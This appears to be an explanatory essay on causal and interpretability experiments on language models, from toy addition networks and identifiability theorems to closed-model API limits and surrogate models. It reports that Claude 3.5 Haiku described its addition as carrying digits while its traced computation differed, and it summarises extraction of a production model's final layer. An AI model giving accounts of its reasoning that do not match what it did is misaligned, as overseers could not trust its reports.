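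Knowing a network's architecture helps somewhat in predicting which algorithm it will learn. When the researchers varied how much of the attention mechanism a network kept, networks with little attention tended to learn Pizza and those with more tended to learn Clock. But the numbers formed circles in only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and in between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The researchers left a detailed analysis of the networks without circles for future work.

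Whether Clock and Pizza count as different mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share an abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves a single number. Similarly, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14. This description can be true of both networks even though only the Clock multiplies coordinates.

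Recurrent networks can differ in this way too. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) trained 50 networks from different starting weights on each of four neuroscience tasks, and compared their behaviour, internal dynamics and weights separately. How much they differed depended on task complexity, network width and details of the training.

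### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Commercial language models also add in unexpected ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Outsiders couldn't have done this study because it required the model's weights, which the researchers had because they worked at Anthropic.

They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, that trains a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, units that each respond to few texts and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features influence each other and the output. The graph describes the substitute, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

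For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

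The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Training did not require the model's explanations to match the way it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

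An outsider who asked the same question would have got a correct answer and a plausible explanation. Mistakes might have been more informative. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, but a poor estimate of the size could give either 85 or 105, and a forgotten carry can't explain 105. This evidence isn't available for sums that the model always gets right.

An intervention in another context supports the last-digit path. The same 6 + 9 feature was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

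The evidence is weaker for the path that estimates the size. The graphs are also incomplete, and the researchers say they get satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model might therefore have a carrying step that the substitute missed. The study shows that the model's explanation doesn't match the computation the researchers traced, but it doesn't show that the model never carries. Other experiments test such self-reports more directly by planting a known concept in the activations and asking the model about it.

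### When the function does determine the weights

The fourth premise of the argument is false for some kinds of network. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two networks with one hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function, and neither has redundant units, they must have the same weights apart from trivial changes. One such change is reordering the units. Another is reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, which doesn't affect the output because v tanh(wx + b) = −v tanh(−wx − b).

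Albertini and Sontag extended this to recurrent networks in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993). They showed that, under weak conditions, two such networks that produce the same outputs from the same inputs have the same number of units and, up to sign reversals, the same weights. In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, Fefferman proved a similar result for deep tanh networks, whose function also determines the number and size of their layers.

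If such a theorem applied to a closed language model, the argument would fail, because someone who knew the model's function exactly could in principle work out its weights, build a copy and run every intervention on that. The sign reversals would not prevent this, since setting a unit to 0.5 in the original corresponds to setting it to −0.5 in the copy.

The examples above don't refute this objection. The two toy programs have no tanh units, and the theorems don't cover purely linear networks. Clock and Pizza give the same answers but different scores, so they don't compute the same function in the sense the theorems require. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the theorems' assumptions.

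The first concerns the type of network. Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, describe their models with two equations:

- New state = σ(A × old state + B × input)
- Output = C × state

A, B and C are matrices of weights, and σ applies the same nonlinear function to each unit. Networks in this class have no gates, so LSTMs and Mamba don't belong to it. Transformers don't either, because they multiply values by attention weights.

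Transformers also have many more ways to change the weights without changing the function. An attention head adds up value vectors v and multiplies the result by a matrix W. If we replace every v with vM and W with M⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix M, the head's output stays the same. But setting the first number in each value vector to zero now generally removes a different part of the head's output.

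The theorems also exclude certain special cases. If two units in a layer have the same incoming weights, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so nobody can recover those outgoing weights separately. To rule out such cases in deep networks, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* assumes, among other things, that the ratio of certain weights is not a fraction with a denominator below some limit. Almost all real numbers meet this condition. But computers store weights with limited precision, so every ratio is a fraction, often with a small denominator. The result might still hold without this condition, since the paper presents its assumptions as more than sufficient.

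The hardest assumption to meet is exact knowledge of the function. An experimenter can make only a finite number of queries, which is never enough if the number of units is unknown. Suppose the experimenter has tested a tanh network with one output on n inputs. We can add n + 1 units with any distinct incoming weights and choose their outgoing weights so that their combined contribution is zero on each tested input. This requires solving n linear equations in n + 1 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution. The larger network agrees with the original on every query but differs on other inputs. If the experimenter knew the number of units, a finite number of exact outputs might be enough.

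Rounding can also hide components that matter in an ablation. Suppose we add the two units tanh(x) − tanh(1.00001x) to a network. Their combined contribution is always smaller than 0.000005, so an interface that rounds to four decimal places would almost never reveal them. But setting either one to zero can change the output by nearly 1. Something like this can happen in a trained model, since some of GPT-2's backup heads contribute little until the main heads are removed.

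An experimenter may not need to know a network's architecture in advance if the network belongs to the family that the theorems cover. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) ask whether a network's function determines its architecture as well as its weights, and write that earlier work suggests it does under suitable conditions. But the experimenter still has to know that the network belongs to the family, and providers of closed models often don't publish the details needed to check.

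The theorems also concern inputs that can vary continuously, whereas a language model's interface accepts only tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prompts, which is too many to test, and even testing them all would give outputs only at separate points. So although the theorems show that the fourth premise is false for some classes of network, they don't provide a way to recover a closed language model's internals from its outputs.

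### Recovering a closed model's last layer

Outsiders have recovered a small part of some closed models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final projection matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. This revealed the width of the models' final hidden states, 1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the exact width for gpt-3.5-turbo.

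This was possible because the last step of a language model is linear. It multiplies the final hidden state g, which might have a few thousand numbers, by a matrix W to give one score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that all the score vectors therefore lie in a space with only as many dimensions as g has numbers, which is the model's width. With enough score vectors, the number of independent directions among them gives this width, and the space they span gives W, up to a change of coordinates.

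Take an invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, g₁ and g₂. Its scores are g₁, g₂ and g₁ + g₂. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so all the score vectors lie in a plane, and an outsider can infer that the width is two. But different matrices fit the same plane:

| | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Scores when g = (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
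| Scores when g = (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Hidden state that gives the scores (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Scores after setting its first number to zero | (0, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 6) |

Both matrices account for all the outputs, but they predict different results for the same ablation, like the two programs that add. In real models, the final normalisation step puts the hidden states on a sphere, which reduces the uncertainty about the matrix to a rotation or reflection.

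An outsider who knew all of W could read an activation but not set one. Given enough of a prompt's scores, they could calculate its final hidden state, but the provider's computer would still run the model unchanged. They could also calculate what the scores would be if the final state were different, but this only describes a change to the output, because only W comes after that state. To learn what an attention head in the middle of the model does, they would need to change it and recompute all the layers above, whose weights they don't have.

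### Several explanations of one network

Full access to the weights would answer every question about the two toy programs. But an explanation of a trained network usually goes beyond the results of individual interventions to describe an algorithm and where the network runs it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one such explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

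They first looked for circuits that still gave all the right answers after they removed the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

A single unit can be interpreted as different logic gates, depending on which activations the researcher counts as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If values above 0.3 count as 1, the unit is an OR gate, but if only values above 0.7 do, it is an AND gate.

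Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for activations that could represent its variables. They swapped these activations between runs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. The researchers acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. The two sets of Mamba-2 heads that passed the same ablation test suggest that it doesn't disappear entirely.

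For a given input and replacement value, experimenters can compute a component's effect exactly, as Méloux and colleagues did in their later study of circuit stability. All the explanations of the XOR network describe the same weights, so a researcher can set any unit to zero and see what happens. The researcher is uncertain about which description of these effects to prefer, whereas an outsider doesn't know the effects themselves.

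Some of the variety may also be harmless, since adding a nearly irrelevant connection to a working circuit makes another circuit that works. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling the network. But existing tests are too weak to establish which algorithm the network runs, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help enough, because simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one in their experiments.

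### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The test that swaps activations between runs comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which says that a network implements an algorithm if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as intervening on the corresponding activations. To find those activations, researchers use an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search, the method used on LSTMs above, allows only rotations and similar linear maps.

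A map can perform part of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The second toy program keeps x₁ and x₂ separate until its last step, but we can describe the pair by its sum and difference, which requires only a rotation and some rescaling. On the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 5 and the difference is −1. If we replace the sum with 10, from a run on 4 and 6, and keep the difference, the pair becomes 4.5 and 5.5 and the program outputs 10. The first program gives the same output when we set h to 10. By this test, the second program already has the sum in its middle layer, even though it hasn't added x₁ and x₂ yet.

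Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem becomes completely general if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
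- The network has enough units, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption explains why the result is possible. If every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to produce the required output.

In practice, the maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task. The algorithm they tested has a single variable, which records whether the first or the second of the two names appears again. With nonlinear maps, swapping this variable always gave the predicted answer in models of every size with random weights. After training, it did so less often in the two smallest models. A random network hasn't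 learned to track names, so the procedure must have come from the map.

Nonlinear maps can also hide where a variable is. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are easier to manipulate in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

These findings weaken the claim that a network implements an algorithm when the only evidence is a successful alignment. They don't undermine ordinary activation patching, which overwrites a chosen head or position without a learned map. Linear maps did better in the experiments, since their success on the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they can also learn part of the task. Sutter and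 colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis.

When the researchers trained a nonlinear map on one set of names, it mostly failed on another. A researcher who claims to have used an alignment map to find an algorithm in a network can therefore test the map on unfamiliar names. They can also try the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights.

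## What the Claude, GPT and Gemini interfaces let an outsider change and read

Even someone who could send a network every possible input and see its exact scores might not be able to tell how it performs addition. People who study commercial models have much less information. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model since the early commercial models GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of whichever token the user specifies. They also know of no closed model that gives its internal states.

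### What the interfaces accept

Researchers usually reach these models through an API, which lets a program send requests and receive answers. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities. A prefill is text that the user writes as the start of an answer and the model continues. The providers call written reasoning "thinking", and the Claude API returns it in thinking blocks.

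The table shows what each interface let an outsider change and read in early November 2026. A dash means the provider's launch notes or guide for the model don't mention the point.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Sampling settings | Log-probabilities | Prefill | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | – | – | – | Always on, text omitted by default |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Can return an error | – | Can return an error | On by default, text omitted unless the user asks for a summary |
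| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | – | – | – | Always on |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | – | Unsupported | Unsupported | – | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | – | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | – | Optional |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Ignored | Not returned | Error | Minimal to high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Deprecated | Not returned | Error | Low to high |
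| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Ignored or rejected | – | Error | Low to high |

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code written for Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 if it uses prefills or sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can lower the model's reasoning effort, but a request to turn reasoning off returns an error.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, doesn't have the "none" option, so it offers no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities.

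Google applies the rules it introduced with Gemini 3.6 Flash to all later Gemini models. The evidence about Gemini's log-probabilities is weaker because it comes from Google's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug, and a reply said that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log-probabilities had worked on two Gemini 3 previews until the day of the post. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google has limited the 2.5 models to past users since September 2026, so a new research group can't use those models.

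The remaining features differ more by provider than by model:

| Feature | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to earlier turns | Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 check whether the context before a thinking block has changed | – | Gemini 3 models require users to return encrypted reasoning when calling tools |
| Fixed versions | Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, retires on 30 November 2026 | Astra has one undated version | Requests for 3.7 Flash have gone to 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026 |
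| Fine-tuning | – | Not available for Astra | Reinforcement learning, in preview since 15 September 2026 |

### The experiments that these limits rule out

| Restriction | Experiment it rules out |
|---|---|
| No sampling settings | Raising the temperature to count rare answers, or lowering it to reduce random variation |
| No log-probabilities | Measuring the log-odds for a prompt in a single run |
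| No prefill | Giving the model the start of a sentence as its own text and observing the next word |
| Reasoning always on | Comparing answers with and without reasoning |
| Reasoning text omitted or summarised | Finding the step of the reasoning that changed with the prompt |
| Check on thinking blocks | Changing the prompt while holding the reasoning fixed |
| No fixed version | Repeating the experiment later on the same model |
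| No fine-tuning | Training the model on one behaviour to see what else changes |

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens appear more often, which helps an experimenter estimate their odds. The system divides every token's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities, so the log-odds between two tokens are also divided by T. Suppose a model produces "is" 100 times as often as "are" at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to the square root of 100, or 10 to 1. Among 1,100 answers that use one of the two words, the experimenter would see "are" about 100 times instead of 11, and could square the new ratio to recover the old one. This works only if the interface accepts temperatures above 1 and doesn't cut off unlikely tokens.

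A setting that the API ignores can do more harm than one it rejects. Someone who runs old code on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the temperature at zero gets ordinary random samples and no error message, so they may mistake chance differences between two answers for an effect of the prompt. The API does reject settings that penalise repeated words on this model, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

Some comparisons are impractical without log-probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of Marissa, who forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something to replace it. A model that has learned about the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but neither is likely to be its first choice. If the probabilities were 0.002 and 0.00002, a thousand samples would contain "leaves" about twice and "water" almost certainly not at all.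 Those counts are too low to estimate the ratio well, whereas log-probabilities would give it directly.

Fine-tuning lets an outsider change the weights without seeing them. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a service that trains a Gemini model to score well on a reward function the user writes in Python. The experimenter can compare the model's behaviour before and after training. They can't tell which weights changed or confine the change to one component, so the experiment tests the causal effect of the training rather than of any part of the network.

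### Testing agreement through an interface

On an open model, a researcher can feed in "The boy near the cars" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are". OpenAI's old Completions endpoint, which continued whatever text it received, allowed nearly the same test, but Astra doesn't support it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The researcher now has to choose among substitutes:

| Version of the test | What the model receives | What the researcher reads | Where it works |
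|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The start of the sentence | The probabilities of both verbs | Open-weight models |
| Prefill | A request to continue, with the sentence as the start of the answer | The next word, over many runs | Older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Instruction with log-probabilities | A request for the next word | Both log-probabilities, if both verbs are on the list | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off |
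| Instruction with sampling | The same request | The next word, over many runs | All three providers |
| Question | Both complete versions, and the question of which is right | The model's choice | All three providers |

Each row is further from the original test than the one before. When the prompt includes an instruction, the verb is part of a new answer instead of a direct continuation of the sentence. If the model repeats the sentence before giving the verb, its first token is "The", and the probabilities for that token don't measure the choice of verb.

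If the model reasons first, the sampled verb measures something else again. Write r for a possible reasoning text. The probability that the answer is "is" is then:

p("is" | prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | prompt) × p("is" | prompt, r)

Suppose that without reasoning the model would choose "is" 85 per cent of the time and "are" the rest. With reasoning, 95 per cent of its reasoning texts note that the subject is "boy", after which it chooses "is" 99.9 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent, the rate stays at 85 per cent. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.85, or about 99.2 per cent. The log-odds have risen from 1.7 to 4.8, although the network's immediate prediction after "cars" is unchanged. On Opus 5.5 the researcher can't turn the reasoning off to check this. They could keep only the answers that arrive without a thinking block, but if the model skips its reasoning mostly on easy sentences,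 that sample will overstate the model's accuracy.

The measure that Finlayson and colleagues used for GPT-2 also fails when probabilities are estimated by sampling, because it divides by the probability of the wrong verb. If a good model never produces the wrong verb in the sample, that probability is estimated as zero and the effect as infinite.

Asking a model which of two sentences is right requires more of it than the direct test, where it only has to predict a verb. The model has to read both verbs, understand a question about grammar and name one of the sentences. Michaelov and colleagues, citing Hu and Levy (2023), call this a metalinguistic task. Earlier research suggests that it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often both, so a study that compares them with open models by asking questions could overestimate the closed ones.

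A network can do well at predicting the verb in a sentence and badly at answering questions about it, or the reverse. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied usually chose the right verb, but nobody had trained it to answer questions. A model could also state the rule for subject-verb agreement correctly without following it when predicting the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar mismatch in addition when it said it carried the 1 but actually computed the sum another way.

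Asking the model how likely it is to write "is" isn't a reliable way to get the probability either. Michaelov and colleagues point out that language models can't directly access their own output probabilities, so the number in the answer may not match the real one.

### Changing the prompt but keeping the reasoning

Suppose a user's first message describes a patient as a man. The model reasons and replies, and the user then asks what to do next. A researcher wants to know whether the word "man" affects the second answer directly or only through the earlier reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they would change "man" to "woman" and keep the old reasoning, which gives the answer written as Y(1, M(0)) in mediation notation. To measure the indirect effect, they would keep "man" and insert the reasoning from a conversation about a woman.

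Anthropic blocks both of these on its newest models. Opus 5.5's API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced a thinking block. If any of these has, the request fails for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, unless the user has chosen to have the thinking block dropped. Older accounts get the error only if they ask for it, so otherwise their requests presumably go through. Fable 5.2 has enforced the check for every account since 9 November.

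The researcher can still edit the first message and leave out the thinking block, but this ablates the reasoning and can't replace a patch. If the second answer changes, the cause may be the word "woman" or the loss of the reasoning. Sending the original conversation without its thinking block as a control would measure the effect of losing the reasoning alone.

At the default setting, the reasoning block's text is empty, so there is no reasoning to copy into an ordinary message. A request that pushes Opus 5.5 to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer may also be refused, under a category Anthropic calls "reasoning_extraction". Experiments that edit the reasoning itself therefore require models that show it.

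Each Claude model can read thinking blocks from only some other models, and the API removes the rest without returning an error. Thinking blocks from Sonnet 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If one laboratory publishes its saved Sonnet 5.5 conversations and another sends them from an unlinked account to repeat the study, the requests succeed, but the second laboratory unknowingly ablates the reasoning. Opus 5.5's API reports the removal of blocks that the target model can't read only to users who turn on an optional feature.

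Gemini uses encrypted records called thought signatures. According to *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025), a missing signature causes an error when the model is calling tools. In plain conversation, the user can leave the signature out, but the answers get worse. This allows a crude ablation, except at the minimal thinking level, where a missing signature also returns an error.

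### A system around the network

An experiment on a closed model changes the input to a larger system that contains the network, rather than the network's own input as with an open model. Before the text reaches the model, the provider may add a hidden system prompt, saved information about the user or search results. Software then picks tokens from the model's probabilities, and filters may alter or block the answer. If any of these parts responds to the experimenter's change, the measured effect includes that part's response.

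An outsider can't tell how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from its language model, a difficulty that Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. They report that almost all closed models available through chat interfaces have an undocumented system prompt. If a chatbot's new version writes "the team are" where the old one wrote "the team is", the cause could be training on more British text or one hidden line asking for British usage. Similarly, testing a system that passes sums to a calculator shows little about how its network adds. API users can write their own system prompt, but they can't inspect everything that the provider adds around it.

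The providers' notes contain several examples of parts that an outsider would have to allow for:

- Opus 5.5 runs classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. The API marks their refusals, so an experimenter can separate them from other answers. If the user has turned on automatic fallback, a different model then answers the request.
- A request that doesn't specify the effort ran at high effort on Opus 5 and runs at medium on Opus 5.5. The same code therefore compares two models and two settings at once.
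- Text from three older Claude models carries a watermark, as Anthropic announced on 3 November. On Sonnet 4.6, text may lack it if the request uses unusual sampling settings, which suggests that the watermark affects how the system picks tokens. In that case, the frequency of "is" in a sample may not match the model's own probability.

A provider can route requests to a different model from the one they name. Google (2026) released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October. A study of Gemini 3.7 Flash that was still running then would have switched models partway through, even though its code still named the first one.

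### Which inferences a closed model can support

Changes of this kind are what Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that study, because neither version is available any more. Their third difficulty, the information restriction problem, covers everything the interface doesn't return, from log-probabilities to activations. They combine the three in a table of research goals:

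| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a system can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three are solved | Yes |
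| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, since it may also require training data or code |

The entries for closed models describe a chat system that returns only text. An API can provide more access on some rows. OpenAI offers snapshots, fixed versions of a model that are meant to keep its behaviour consistent, which is part of what Michaelov and colleagues ask for. They also want providers to commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and know of none that does. Astra's only snapshot has the same name as the model, with no date, so users couldn't detect an update from the name alone.

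Their requirements are also stricter than a simple causal claim needs. Suppose a researcher sends two wordings of a prompt many times each, in random order over one afternoon, and the answers differ by more than chance would explain. A hidden prompt or a change of model version halfway through would, on average, affect both groups alike. The researcher can conclude that the wording changed what this system produced that day, but not that the effect will still be there next month or that it comes from the language model itself.

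The credit assignment problem matters less to someone studying the product itself. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, if versions were stable, researchers could evaluate and compare commercial systems as wholes without explaining why one does better. They recommend studying deployed systems when the research is about how those systems affect people. A single harmful answer also proves that a system can produce it.

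Experiments on open-weight models can also be unsound. If the test sentences were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and checking this requires access to the data. Hardware, software versions and rounding of the weights can change a model's behaviour, but with an open-weight model the researcher can at least control and report these.

### Why the providers set these limits

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, where it says Gemini 3's reasoning works best. Lower values, according to the guide, may cause loops or worse answers, particularly in mathematics, but a researcher might want to study those loops. Basu Mallick and Schmid write that thought signatures preserve the model's chain of reasoning from one request to the next. Google restricted the 2.5 models to save capacity.

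The companies don't give reasons for other limits. In its guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google only suggests other ways for people who used prefills to control the format of an answer, such as a system instruction. OpenAI doesn't explain the loss of log-probabilities in its guide to GPT-6. It may want to return fewer numbers because outsiders have recovered the final layer of some of its models from their outputs, but this is a guess. Anthropic doesn't justify the check on thinking blocks in its notes on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The name of the "reasoning_extraction" category suggests that Anthropic wants to stop people from copying the reasoning, perhaps to train other models on it.

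### Internal access from a distance

A model can be open to internal experiments even when it runs on someone else's computers. Michaelov and colleagues describe two public services, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States and eDIF in Europe, that give researchers remote access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. The software tool NNsight makes those states easier to change.

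An experiment such as the patch from "the capital of Italy is" to "the capital of France is" requires sending little data over the internet. The researcher's program sends the two sentences and names a layer and a position, and the server returns the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris". The weights stay on the server, as they do with a commercial API.

Secrecy might explain why closed models offer no patching. NDIF and eDIF allow patching remotely, so the distance between researcher and machine can't be the reason, but they have no secrets to protect because anyone can download the weights of the models they host. A company that returned activations would reveal much more than a final layer. It could instead let outsiders choose an intervention and receive only the resulting text or probabilities, although enough of those results might also help someone copy the model. Anthropic already intervenes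 on Claude's internals for its own research, as Lindsey and colleagues did on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

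## Sentence deletion: can open models explain closed ones?

Researchers who can't patch a closed model can still experiment on its prompt. They can also run internal experiments on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that the results hold for the closed one. They need evidence that the results carry over, because two networks can give the same answers through different computations. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta looked for such evidence by deleting sentences from the same prompts in open and closed models and comparing how the answers changed.

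### What a deletion changes

Suppose a passage reads "The lighthouse opened in 1870. It closed in 1982. The town bought it in 1990", and the question is whether the lighthouse has closed. A researcher runs the model on the full prompt, then again without "It closed in 1982". The researcher chose what to delete, and the weights, the instructions and the question stay the same, so the difference between the two outputs is the total effect of the deletion on this prompt. This is a causal experiment, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

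The experiment doesn't show how the network computes its output. One attention head might copy "closed" to the last position, or several might compare the dates.

Deleting a sentence also changes more than the information in the prompt. Deleting "The lighthouse opened in 1870" removes no evidence about the closure, but it leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. The prompt becomes shorter, later sentences move to earlier positions, and the passage may no longer read like ordinary text. Replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length would keep the length and positions roughly constant. Repetition is another problem, because if two sentences both say that the lighthouse has closed, deleting only one may change nothing, much as ablating one of several redundant LSTM units did little harm.

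In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) ran a related experiment, asking closed GPT and Claude models to guess writers' personality traits from their texts. They masked words about topics and demographics and kept function words and words for emotions and styles of thinking. If a model still calls a writer extraverted after the masking, the remaining words are enough for that label, but the model may have relied on the topic when it saw the full text. They cite earlier work that makes this point about reduced inputs in general. The effect of length is hard to isolate because the three sets of texts, which averaged 17, 89 and 672 words, also came from different genres.

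### From two log-probabilities to the last layer

With log-probabilities, a researcher can connect the effect of a deletion to the model's last layer. Let z be the final hidden state after normalisation. Each token t has an output vector uₜ, and its score is z · uₜ. The model turns the scores into log-probabilities by subtracting a constant:

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C, where C = log Σₛ exp(z · uₛ)

C depends on the score of every token in the vocabulary, so an outsider who receives only a few log-probabilities can't calculate it. But it is the same for all tokens and cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

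log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

The log-odds therefore measure how far z extends along the direction v. If a deletion changes z to z′, its effect on the log-odds is (z − z′) · v. We can work through one deletion in an invented model with two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary. The output vectors are (1, 0.5) for "true", (0, 1) for "false" and (0, 0) for the third token, so v is (1, −0.5).

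| | Full prompt | Sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state z | (2, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Scores for "true", "false" and the third token | 2.5, 1, 0 | 1.5, 2, 0 |
| Constant C | 2.77 | 2.55 |
| Log-probability of "true" | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| Log-probability of "false" | −1.77 | −0.55 |
| Log-odds | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An outsider who sees only the two rows of log-probabilities calculates an effect of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. Someone with access to the hidden states gets the same result from the change in z, (1.5, −1), since 1.5 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.

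Suppose deleting another sentence changes z by (1, 2). This change is larger, with a length of 2.24 instead of 1.80, but 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, so the log-odds stay at 1.5. The effect depends on the size of the change and its direction relative to v, and the outsider can't measure the two separately.

Chlenski and colleagues sum the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", so the link to a single direction is approximate.

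### Eleven models and four measures of agreement

The study covers eleven models from four families. The researchers ran Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They used APIs for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Half of the six "closed" models in the results are therefore Llamas with public weights. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returns log-probabilities.

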